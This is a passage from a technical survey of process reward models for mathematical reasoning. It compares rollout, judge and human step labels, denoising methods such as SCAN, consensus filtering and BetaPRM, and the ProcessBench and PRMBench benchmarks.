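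Dividing the success rate after a step by the completer's self-confidence compensates for a completer that often fails for reasons unrelated to the step. If the completer solves a problem half the time, a success rate of 0.5 after a step becomes a label of 1. Sun, Du and colleagues use a similar ratio to decide whether a step passes. A correct step from which every rollout failed still gets a label of 0. For those steps, SCAN relies on leaving out hard problems.

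With SCAN, the share of wrongly labelled solutions fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. Ding and colleagues measured this against ProcessBench's human labels because their own training solutions have none. Part of the drop probably comes from discarding hard problems rather than correcting labels. Qwen, the stronger model, ended up with more noise than Llama, which is consistent with many of the remaining errors being recoveries.

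A PRM trained on 101,000 of these solutions scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K. A PRM trained on 197,000 solutions, with labels from two more completers, scored 59.1. The paper's headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, is relative to an untrained model prompted to find errors. Ding and colleagues also used ProcessBench to study the noise and to compare different tolerances around step *j*, so the method may be partly tuned to it.

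On olympiad problems, the larger SCAN model located the error in 44.2% of flawed solutions, compared with 35.7% for the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. But it accepted only 47.8% of flawless solutions, while the other PRM accepted 87.3%. It may reject so many correct steps because SCAN trains on problems that a small completer usually solves, which gives the model few examples of correct steps in hard problems.

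SCAN also cannot find errors in solutions with correct final answers, because it never checks their steps. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that rollouts alone cannot guarantee sound reasoning. In a small sample of 60 errors, their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 misunderstandings of a concept or formula.

### Discounting rollouts that repair the step

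To account for recoveries, Xie and colleagues run eight rollouts from a step and have a language model read those that reach the right answer. If the model finds a later passage that explicitly revises or contradicts the step, that rollout counts as a failure in the step's label. In the multiplication example, the two rollouts that changed 78 to 68 would no longer count as successes, and the hard label would drop from 1 to 0.

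The language model's task is easier than checking the mathematics, because it only has to recognise a correction that the completer has written out. It can still miss a rollout that recalculates 17 × 24 from the start without mentioning the earlier mistake. This part of the method also does not help when a weak completer fails from a correct step.

Xie and colleagues compared the resulting labels with human labels from PRM800K, using seven completers and a judge with 7 billion parameters. Three of the completers show the range:

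| Completer | Accuracy, ordinary hard labels | Accuracy, repairs discounted | F1, ordinary hard labels | F1, repairs discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 66.9% | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% | 0.549 | 0.680 |

The correction improved the labels from every completer, and the smallest completer had the highest F1 both before and after it. F1 here describes the labels on individual steps and is not comparable with a ProcessBench score. A larger judge, with 14 billion parameters, raised accuracy in most cases but did not always raise F1. Even after the correction, about three in ten labels disagreed with the human labels.

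The second part of the method deals with errors that remain, especially correct steps from which all rollouts failed. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels and then have it score the training steps. Where its score *r* differs from the current label *y* by more than a threshold δ, the score becomes the new label:

$$y^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y|>\delta\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

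They repeat this three times with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a correct step has a label of 0 and the PRM gives it 0.9, the next PRM trains on 0.9. This can correct label errors caused by sampling or by occasional failures of the completer, because the PRM has seen many similar steps with the right label. It is less likely to fix an error that the completer makes consistently. If the completer always repairs a certain kind of mistake without comment, the PRM learns to score that mistake highly, and its score matches the false label.

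The method assumes that most labels are correct when relabelling begins, so a strong disagreement between a label and a prediction more likely means that the label is wrong. Xie and colleagues describe the noise at that point as low, but they found disagreement on roughly 30% of steps in their comparison with PRM800K.

The PRMs nevertheless improved. Their average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 with repairs discounted, and to 57.4 after relabelling. The accuracies published beside the 44.3 imply about 47 instead, which would attribute more of the gain to the judge. One solution in the paper treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, the one trained on corrected labels scored it 42.6, and the final one scored it 35.8.

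### Athena: agreement between a weak and a strong completer

Wang, Liu and colleagues also want labels that don't depend on the completer. They label each step once with a weak completer and once with a strong one, and keep only the steps on which the two hard labels agree.

| Step | Weak completer | Strong completer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but hard to continue from | 0 | 1 | dropped |
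| Wrong, and only the strong completer repairs it | 0 | 1 | dropped |
| Wrong, and both repair it | 1 | 1 | kept with a false 1 |
| Correct, and both fail | 0 | 0 | kept with a false 0 |

The filter treats a hard correct step the same as a wrong step that the strong completer repaired, because both produce the same pair of labels. It therefore removes both kinds of error but also loses some difficult correct steps. It also removes some sampling errors, because an unlucky result passes the filter only if it occurs with both completers.

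Wang, Liu and colleagues checked rollout labels against human labels on 50 problems from PRM800K, using eight rollouts per step. Labels from the weak completer, Mistral-7B-Instruct, were right for 78.2% of steps, and those from the strong one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for 83.4%. When the two completers' labels agreed, they were right 94.1% of the time. These figures imply that the labels agreed on about 70% of steps, because exactly one of two conflicting yes-or-no labels must be right. If the completers' errors were independent, matching labels would be right about 94.7% of the time, so the two seem to have shared few errors on this sample.

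The labels in the training set came from a different pair, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These models belong to the same family and may share more errors, so the 94.1% figure may not apply to the dataset.

That dataset has only about 5,000 solutions, many of them to problems that combine text and images. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one PRM on it and another on 300,000 solutions with ordinary rollout labels, then used each PRM to choose among eight answers. Accuracy on the visual mathematics benchmark MathVista was 75.2% with the small dataset and 75.5% with the large one. On WeMath, a second benchmark, it was 46.4% with both. Producing the small dataset took about a forty-fifth of the GPU hours needed for the large one.

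Better labels explain only part of this efficiency. Without any other improvements to training, a PRM trained on 5,000 randomly chosen solutions reached 73.1% on MathVista, and one trained on the 5,000 filtered solutions reached 74.1%. The filter therefore added one point, and most of the 300,000 solutions seem to have added little.

The finished PRM had an F1 of 65.9 on VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled solution steps for problems with images. VisualPRM-8B, an earlier PRM for such problems, had 62.0, and random guessing scores 50. But the new PRM started from an ORM trained on about 600,000 solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter.

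### Positive labels with very low success rates

A step gets the same hard label whether one of its 16 rollouts succeeds or all of them do. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that steps with very few successes behave like wrong steps that have been labelled correct. They call a step reliable if its success probability is above a threshold, and calculate the chance that a step with *k* successes is unreliable. If all success probabilities are equally likely beforehand and the threshold is 0.2, the chance is 88% for a step with one success in 16 and about 0.3% for a step with eight.

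They then model unreliable labels as random flips and work out the effect on training. With a share η of the labels flipped, the average squared size of the update from one step is proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta$$

where *q* is the probability that an ideal PRM would give to the step's being correct. The part that depends on *q* reflects how informative the step is. It shrinks as η grows and disappears when a quarter of the labels are flipped, leaving only noise.

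In this argument, reliability means success probability, so the argument cannot show that low-success steps are wrong. A correct step in a very hard problem also has few successful rollouts. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that many such steps exist. They trained on VisualPRM400K, a dataset with 3.17 million steps and 16 rollouts per step, and tested on VisualProcessBench's human labels. Changing the labels of low-success positives to 0 did not help, as it should have if most of them were wrong steps.

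| Training label | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least one rollout succeeds | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| 1 if at least two succeed | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| 1 if at least three succeed | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft label | 61.5 | 62.2 |

Both models got worse as the rule became stricter, and soft labels did worst. Li and colleagues conclude that steps labeled correct when few of their rollouts succeed include both hard correct steps and false positives, and that a stricter rule mislabels the hard correct steps as incorrect.

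Instead of changing labels, they choose which solutions to train on. Only 3.57% of the steps in VisualPRM400K have a label of 0, so many solutions have no negative steps to learn from. Their score for a solution *x* favours a mixture of positive and negative steps and high success rates among the positive ones:

$$\mathrm{BIS}(x) = \left[\,u(1-u)+\alpha\,\right]R$$

Here *u* is the share of steps with a label of 1, *R* is the average success rate of those steps, and α is 0.05. A hypothetical solution with eight positive and two negative steps scores 0.168 if *R* is 0.8 and 0.042 if *R* is 0.2. A solution with no negative steps and an *R* of 0.95 scores 0.048, far below the mixed solution with an *R* of 0.8.

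For InternVL2.5-8B, the top-scoring 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random 10%. The method can avoid some errors from weak completers, recoveries and sampling, but it doesn't correct any of them. A wrong step still looks reliable if most rollouts repair it.

Another comparison weakens the claim that positive steps with low success rates are mainly harmful. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on the 25% of solutions with the lowest average success rates, it scored 64.2, compared with 63.4 for a random 25%. The low-success solutions contain about three and a half times as many negative steps, which apparently outweighed the extra noise. Training on the 25% with the most reliable positive steps gave a score of 62.8.

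### Learning how reliable a score is

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset but focuses on sampling error. A soft label of 0.75 may come from 12 successes in 16 rollouts, and another 16 rollouts could easily give 10 or 14. Its model, BetaPRM, predicts a range of plausible success probabilities for each step instead of a single number. It describes the range by a mean μ, which serves as the step's score, and a concentration κ, which is high when the range is narrow.

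Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the observed count of *k* successes in *N* rollouts. With α = μκ, β = (1 − μ)κ and *B* for the beta function, the loss is

$$L = -\log\left[\binom{N}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;N-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\right]$$

If the model predicts a mean μ of 0.5 with a very high κ, eight successes in 16 have a probability of 20% and 12 successes only 3%. If κ is 2, all 17 possible counts have the same probability, about 6%. High confidence therefore lowers the loss when the count is close to the prediction and raises it when it isn't. A further term in the loss penalises a high κ when μ is far from the observed success rate.

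Treating the label as a count would change little without κ, which estimates how far the score can be trusted. If the model predicted only a success probability, and every step had the same number of rollouts, *N*, the loss would be *N* times the ordinary cross-entropy loss on soft labels, plus a constant.

However, BetaPRM's estimate is about the success probability, not whether the step is correct. If a completer repairs a kind of mistake in 15 of 16 rollouts, BetaPRM can learn to give that mistake a high score with high confidence. It also can't correct for a weak completer that consistently fails from correct steps.

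Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM with four underlying models. With each, they selected one of 16 solutions by its average step score minus a penalty for uncertain steps. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a PRM trained on soft labels. Using the uncertainty estimates to help decide when to stop generating solutions reduced token use by 17% to 34% and slightly raised accuracy.

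BetaPRM shows no comparable gain on the human labels in VisualProcessBench. Its F1 differed from the soft-label PRM's by −0.6 to +1.2 points, depending on the underlying model. It scored 61.0 with InternVL2.5-8B and 62.9 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the data-efficiency study, the same two models scored 65.1 and 65.6 after training on plain hard labels from the same dataset.

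## The Qwen team's comparison of human, rollout and judge labels

After a disappointing first attempt with rollout labels, Zhang and colleagues tested whether label errors make the trained PRM worse. For that attempt, they had collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each, and run eight rollouts from every step. PRMs trained on the resulting hard and soft labels each scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while one trained on PRM800K, a much smaller dataset, scored 56.5. None of the three chose answers better than majority voting.

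### Four training sets and two tests

To find out whether the labels were to blame, the team compared PRMs trained on four sets of labels.

| Labels | Samples | Solutions written by | Labels made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | a fine-tuned GPT-4 | people |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters | LLemma-7B as completer |
| Rollouts (the team's own) | 860,000 | Qwen2-Math-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct as completer |
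| Judge | the same 860,000 | Qwen2-Math-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge |

The team gave the judge the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and instructed it to check each paragraph in turn, explain any error and stop at the first one. For the human labels, the team removed samples that overlapped with the test problems. The remaining 264,000 samples still outnumber the solutions in PRM800K, presumably because each alternative step that a labeller rated counts as a separate sample.

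The PRMs had 7 billion parameters and started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For the best-of-8 test, the same model generated eight solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks, and each PRM picked the solution with the highest product of step scores.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy, average | First-error F1, average |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Rollouts, own | 65.9% | 40.1 |
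| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| No reward model (majority voting) | 66.2% | – |

Excluding Math-Shepherd, the two tests rank the labels in opposite orders, partly because best-of-8 also rewards right answers reached through faulty steps. But the best-of-8 scores differ very little. The team's rollout labels beat the human labels by 1.0 point on average, mostly because of Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level problems. The rollout PRM solved 41.9% of these and the human-label PRM 37.1%, a difference of 13 problems. On the other six benchmarks, the average lead is 0.4 points.

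The ranking also depends on how the team combined the step scores. When they used the lowest step score instead of the product, the average for PRM800K rose from 64.9% to 65.6%, close to the 65.9% for their own rollout labels with the product. The four PRMs differ much more on the first-error test, where the best scored 27.6 points above the worst.

### Results by difficulty

ProcessBench has four parts. GSM8K is the easiest, followed by MATH, and the other two, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, contain olympiad-level problems.

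| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Rollouts, own | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels scored highest of the four. A good completer nearly always finishes such a problem from a correct step, so eight failed completions are strong evidence of a mistake. On OlympiadBench, the same PRM scored 19.4, less than half the score of the PRM trained on human labels. The human labels covered only MATH problems but produced the best PRM on both olympiad sets.

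The PRM trained on judge labels scored an average of 6.4 points higher than the one trained on the team's rollout labels over all four parts, and 12.8 points higher with GSM8K left out. The judge labels worked less well on GSM8K's easy problems, where the PRM trained on them located only 44.0% of the errors while accepting 99.0% of the flawless solutions.

The two PRMs trained on rollout labels both do badly on OlympiadBench, but in different ways:

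| Training labels | Errors located in flawed solutions | Flawless solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Judge | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Rollouts, own | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 7.4% | 93.8% |

The Math-Shepherd PRM flagged an error in only 6% of the flawless solutions, so when it failed to locate the error in a flawed solution, it had probably accepted the whole solution. The PRM trained on the team's own rollouts flagged an error in 59% of the flawless solutions. It probably flagged many of the flawed ones too, but at the wrong step.

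A model that has learned to predict success would be expected to show the second pattern. If the completer seldom solves olympiad problems, many correct steps in them get a label of 0, and the PRM learns to give low scores to steps in hard problems. The Math-Shepherd PRM's leniency is harder to explain, and Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation. The PRM may have learned from the cruder mistakes of small, older models, and so give high scores to fluent olympiad solutions even when they are wrong.

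The researchers took the team's higher score, 40.1 against 28.9 for Math-Shepherd, as a sign that rollout labels keep improving with more data. This inference is doubtful because the two datasets also differ in their problems, policies and completers. The first attempt is a better guide. It had six to eight solutions for each of 500,000 problems, or at least three million samples, which is over three times the 860,000, but its PRM scored almost the same, at 40.2.

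### What the design isolates

The comparison between judge and rollout labels is well controlled because both PRMs were trained on the same 860,000 solutions. The 6.4-point difference between them therefore comes from the labels, apart from any variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't report.

The result applies to one judge and one family of completers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2 when the team had it find errors in ProcessBench directly. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model of the same size specialised for mathematics, scored only 45.5, and its labels might well have been worse than the rollout labels. The judge's labels were better than the rollout labels even though it worked without the answer key that rollouts need.

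The human labels were at a disadvantage because they covered fewer than a third as many samples as the rollout or judge labels, all from one policy and one collection of problems. But they may have benefited from how OpenAI chose the solutions. It selected ones that had fooled an earlier PRM, and estimated that this made each labelled solution about as useful as 2.6 random ones. The 16.4-point difference between the human labels and the team's rollouts therefore reflects both the quality of the labels and the choice of solutions.

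### Consensus filtering

Judge and rollout labels come from different procedures, so they should often be wrong on different solutions. A rollout can repair an earlier error and so hide it. A judge avoids this problem because it doesn't continue the solution, but it can misjudge a difficult argument. Zhang and colleagues therefore cleaned their data by keeping a solution only if the rollout and judge labels agreed on the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed.

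A verdict is more likely to be right when the rollouts and the judge both reach it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a solution has nine steps, so there are ten possible verdicts (no error, or a first error at one of the nine steps). The rollouts give the right verdict half the time and the judge 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong verdicts, their verdicts match and are right for 30% of solutions, and match but are wrong for about 2%. The filter then keeps about a third of the solutions, and 93% of those have the right label.

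Real mistakes are spread less evenly. If the judge misses a subtle slip and the completer corrects it, neither marks an error, and the solution stays in the dataset with a false label. The filter also removes solutions on which the two sources disagree for good reason, such as correct solutions to problems the completer cannot finish.

On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the filtered data did far better than the one trained on all the rollout labels and about as well as the one trained on all the judge labels. In the best-of-8 test, the three differed little. The team presents this as a gain in data efficiency, since 40% of the data was enough to match the full set of judge labels. But the saving is only in training, because the team had to label every solution both ways to apply the filter, which takes more compute than either method alone.

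It is also unclear how much the agreement itself contributed, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a PRM on a random 40% of the judge-labelled solutions. If that PRM had also matched one trained on the full set, the result would show only that the team had used more judge-labelled data than it needed.

### Thresholds, and hard against soft labels

The team ran further experiments on three million solutions with rollout labels. In one, they varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Results on both tests got worse as this threshold rose, and requiring only one success worked best.

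Li, Huang and colleagues later got the same result for problems with images, and concluded that a stricter rule mislabels correct steps in hard problems. That fits the Qwen team's results on OlympiadBench, where their rollout PRM already rejected most flawless solutions under the lenient rule. But a lenient rule can wrongly label steps as positive, as *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out for a PRM that guides the writing of software tests.

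In the other experiment, the team compared hard and soft labels before and after consensus filtering, which reduced the three million solutions to 1.5 million. Before filtering, the two performed about equally. After filtering, both improved, but hard labels did substantially better on both tests.

Zhang and colleagues think that errors in the unfiltered data hid the difference. They prefer hard labels because a step is either correct or not, so a fractional label on a correct step blurs the distinction that the PRM has to learn. They also say that eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of the fraction.

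The way the filter works offers a further explanation. It compares where the judge and the rollouts place the first error, which for the rollouts is the first step with a hard label of 0. Agreement therefore directly supports the hard labels but not the fractions used as soft labels. A correct step with three successful rollouts out of eight keeps its soft label of 0.375 after filtering, so the PRM still learns to give it a low score.

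The team trained the PRM on hard labels with cross-entropy loss and the one on soft labels with squared error, so a difference between them could come partly from the loss. This makes the preference for hard labels less certain. In other studies, SCOPE's results slightly favour hard labels, and OmegaPRM's favour soft ones.

Ding and colleagues got their best results from SCAN's mixture of soft labels near the apparent first error and hard labels elsewhere. With hard labels throughout, the PRM soon overfitted to the label errors, and soft labels throughout also limited its performance. This is compatible with the Qwen team's finding, because consensus filtering removes many solutions in which the rollouts misplaced the error. SCAN has no judge, so its labels have to allow for an error that may be a step or two off.

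### Qwen2.5-Math-PRM

The team trained its released models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, on hard labels from large-scale rollouts, keeping only solutions on which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with the labels. It used no human step labels in training.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy, average | First-error F1, average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 |
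| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the team's ORM | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The smaller model scored 17 points higher than the PRM trained on human labels and did better on all four parts of ProcessBench. On OlympiadBench, it located 55.7% of the errors and accepted 85.5% of the flawless solutions, so it avoided both failures seen in the other rollout-trained PRMs. It also outscored GPT-4o, which scored 61.9, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, well ahead of both Qwen models.

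Filtering alone cannot account for the released 7B model's higher score. Filtering the 860,000 solutions produced a PRM about as good as the one trained on judge labels, which scored 46.5, about 27 points below the released model. The later training set was about four times as large after filtering, and its solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math models as well as Qwen2-Math. Either change could have contributed, but the paper does not test them separately.

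*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* objects that labels from a stronger language model merely distil that model's abilities into the PRM. Ding and colleagues make the same objection to consensus filtering. Yet the 7B PRM scored 12 points above its judge on ProcessBench, so it did more than copy the judge's verdicts. The rollouts added information from the answer key, and the filter removed many of the judge's mistakes. The method still needs a judge accurate enough for its agreement with the rollouts to be informative.

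The PRMs offer only a small gain over simpler methods for choosing answers. In the best-of-8 test, the 72B PRM beat the team's ORM of the same size by 0.4 points. With 64 solutions per problem and a partly different set of benchmarks, the ORM beat the 72B PRM, 60.5% to 59.2%, and the 7B PRM scored just below majority voting, 56.1% to 56.3%. The 7B PRM also scored below majority voting when choosing among eight solutions from a 72-billion-parameter policy.

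### Later results

Later papers often compare their PRMs with the 56.5 for human labels and the 28.9 for Math-Shepherd. Both figures go back to the Qwen team, so repeating them does not independently confirm them. Ding and colleagues took theirs from the ProcessBench paper by Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the label comparison. The table in FreePRM has the same averages to the decimal. The two figures are best read as the results of one training run for each dataset.

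Sun, Du and colleagues report that a PRM trained on Epic50k, their set of 50,000 steps with rollout labels, did significantly better than PRMs trained on other public datasets. Epic50k's labels came from a stricter test and many more rollouts than Math-Shepherd's, so how well rollout labels work seems to depend heavily on how carefully the rollouts are run.

The SCAN results also go against the Qwen ranking, though less than the averages suggest. SCAN's larger PRM, trained without a judge or human labels, scored 59.1, compared with 56.5 for PRM800K.

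| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 197,000 samples | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

Nearly all of SCAN's advantage comes from GSM8K. Denoising narrowed the gap on olympiad problems, but SCAN is still 4.8 points behind on OlympiadBench, so each kind of label still does better on the same kind of problems as before.

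Ding and colleagues also reran the best-of-8 test on four benchmarks, giving every PRM the same solutions. This time the PRM trained on human labels beat majority voting, by 69.3% to 68.7%, while Math-Shepherd's reached 68.3%. SCAN and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B tied at 70.1%, although the Qwen model is 14 points better at finding errors. Leaving out the three benchmarks on which PRM800K had trailed majority voting by the most, and scoring each solution by its weakest step, were enough to change the ranking.

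In best-of-8 tests, PRMs trained on ordinary rollout labels have continued to do worse than majority voting. Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solve problems from four benchmarks. Majority voting reached 75.8%, while three published PRMs of this kind scored between 71.9% and 74.2%. The lowest, a Math-Shepherd PRM, fell below the 72.7% reached by taking the policy's single most likely answer.

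Math-Shepherd's low first-error score also does not show how much a PRM could learn from its problems, since Sun, Liu and colleagues reached 53.0 using copied outcome labels with the same problems and base model. They also used a different loss, so the improvement may come as much from how they treated doubtful labels as from where the labels came from. The two approaches performed about equally well at choosing among up to 128 solutions to MATH problems.

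The strongest 7B results that Ding and colleagues list for ProcessBench come from models trained on combined labels. UniversalPRM-7B, trained on 690,000 samples with both rollouts and supervision from a larger model, scored 74.3, just above the Qwen model's 73.5. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, studied solutions in which the policy reflects on its own work. They report that their annotation method produced a better PRM than rollout labels did, with less data.

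### Human and automatic labels on the same solutions

The Qwen comparison does not show how well human labels would have performed on the team's own solutions. Several studies have labeled the same steps in two ways, mostly to measure agreement. On solutions from PRM800K, rollout labels matched human labels on 61% to 83% of steps, depending on the completer and the sample.

Two studies from 2026 found higher agreement outside mathematics. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, the researchers inspected 450 automatic step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. Correcting existing labels tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. The researchers' PRM agreed with the corrected labels on 77% of steps. In *PRO-Step*, which trains a PRM for systems that search documents to answer questions, the researchers annotated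 50 solutions themselves and agreed with a language model judge, QwQ-32B, on 84% of steps.

To measure how much worse a PRM would perform after switching labels, a developer has to train two PRMs on the same solutions, one with each set of labels. Agreement between the labels doesn't measure this, because randomly scattered errors may do little damage, while a smaller number concentrated on hard problems can train the PRM to reject correct work.

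Gadetsky and colleagues compared human labels with a language model's own judgments. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the solutions from PRM800K without the labels, adding a plus or minus sign after each step. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to these signs to score every possible position of the first error. Several solutions were placed in one sequence so that earlier ones served as examples for later ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM, called uPRM, to favour positions with high scores.

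Scoring solutions jointly could produce a very high score when every solution in the sequence had its error marked at the same position, regardless of where the real errors were. The researchers had to add a correction. With this correction, uPRM located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when judging each solution separately. The largest gains were on the two olympiad sets.

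In best-of-8 tests, uPRM was competitive with PRMs trained on human step labels. Training uPRM took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM with the same architecture trained on human labels of the same data. On these solutions, a developer who only wanted to choose among finished answers would therefore have gained little from paying for human labels.

The corresponding experiment for rollouts would train one PRM on PRM800K's human labels and another on rollout labels for the same solutions. Two teams (Xie and colleagues; Wang, Liu and colleagues) had already run rollouts on some of those solutions, but used the results to check the accuracy of the labels. It is therefore still unknown how much of the 16-point gap in the Qwen study comes from the labels themselves.

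## ProcessBench and best-of-N: why two tests rank the labels differently

In the Qwen team's comparison, the PRM trained on human labels did best on the first-error test, while the one trained on rollout labels did best in best-of-8. Best-of-N checks only final answers, so it suits a model that has learned to predict success.

### Building ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, write the solutions, using only the stronger models for OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They chose 400 solutions for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the other sets. In each group, half the solutions had the right final answer.

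The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an entrance exam. They marked the earliest error in each solution or recorded that there was none. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification.

One problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution's second step correctly reduces 568° to 208°. The third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and so turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). The fourth step correctly rewrites this as cos 28°, but it carries over the third step's error. The right answer is 152. The benchmark's label for this solution is the third step.

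Even these annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solution but still told them to check every step of the model's solution. DeepMind had also given its annotators reference solutions, while OpenAI had chosen not to.

Three people annotated each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. They dropped the solution if no three of the five agreed. They also dropped solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the annotators had found no error (under 1%). In all, they discarded about 30%, which left 3,400 solutions.

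| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| Flawless solutions | 193 | 406 | 339 | 241 |
| First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three annotators agreed, flawless solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

The agreement figures cover only the solutions the researchers kept. Even among these, 26.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions needed five annotators, so two of the five disagreed with the final label. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some olympiad labels may be wrong and that the discarded solutions may have included the hardest problems. The benchmark is therefore probably somewhat easier than the solutions it was drawn from, and nobody knows what a perfect judge would score on it.

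### Kinds of error in PRMBench

ProcessBench records where the first error is but not what kind of error it is. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench*, a benchmark that scores nine abilities separately. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a particular kind of error. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

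| Group | What the PRM has to do |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | notice redundant steps and circular reasoning |
| Soundness | notice false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they don't hold, and false claims made with great confidence |
| Sensitivity | notice missing conditions and subtly altered statements, and accept different correct solutions to the same problem |

A correct but redundant step counts as a fault here, though it would pass in ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's smaller released PRM, averaged 71.0 on soundness but only 49.0 on redundancy, where random guessing scores about 50. Training labels that record only correctness don't train a PRM to mark down a correct step that adds nothing. ReasonEval-7B, a PRM trained to score redundancy as well as validity, scored 61.0 on redundancy.

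### Right answers with wrong steps

Half the solutions that Zheng and colleagues chose had the right answer, but annotators found errors in 3.5% of these on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions were selected from the output of several models, so these percentages are not the error rate of any one policy.

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team manually checked solutions from a single policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They had it write eight solutions to each problem from the same four collections, then randomly sampled solutions with correct answers. A substantial share of these contained wrong steps, and this share also grew with problem difficulty.

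Such solutions can put a PRM that is better at detecting errors at a disadvantage in best-of-N. Suppose a policy generates two solutions to an olympiad problem. Solution A has the right answer but an invalid third step. Solution B has a wrong answer because of a subtle mistake that neither of two PRMs detects. The first PRM detects the invalid step in A, scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.6, and gets no credit because it picks B. The second PRM misses the invalid step, scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, and gets full credit for picking A.

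A careful PRM does no worse if the pool also contains a sound solution with the right answer, but on hard problems it may not. If two of eight solutions have the right answer and each has a 52% chance of being flawed, both are flawed 27% of the time, assuming the flaws are independent. On GSM8K, where the chance is 3.5%, both are flawed in about one in 800 problems.

Best-of-N also separates PRMs poorly. Song and colleagues ran a best-of-8 test on MATH and OlympiadBench with seven PRMs, whose average accuracies ranged from 72.7% to 75.1%, while their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. The researchers compared the rankings using Somers' D, which is roughly the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was −0.05, so the best-of-8 results gave almost no indication of which PRM was better at judging steps.

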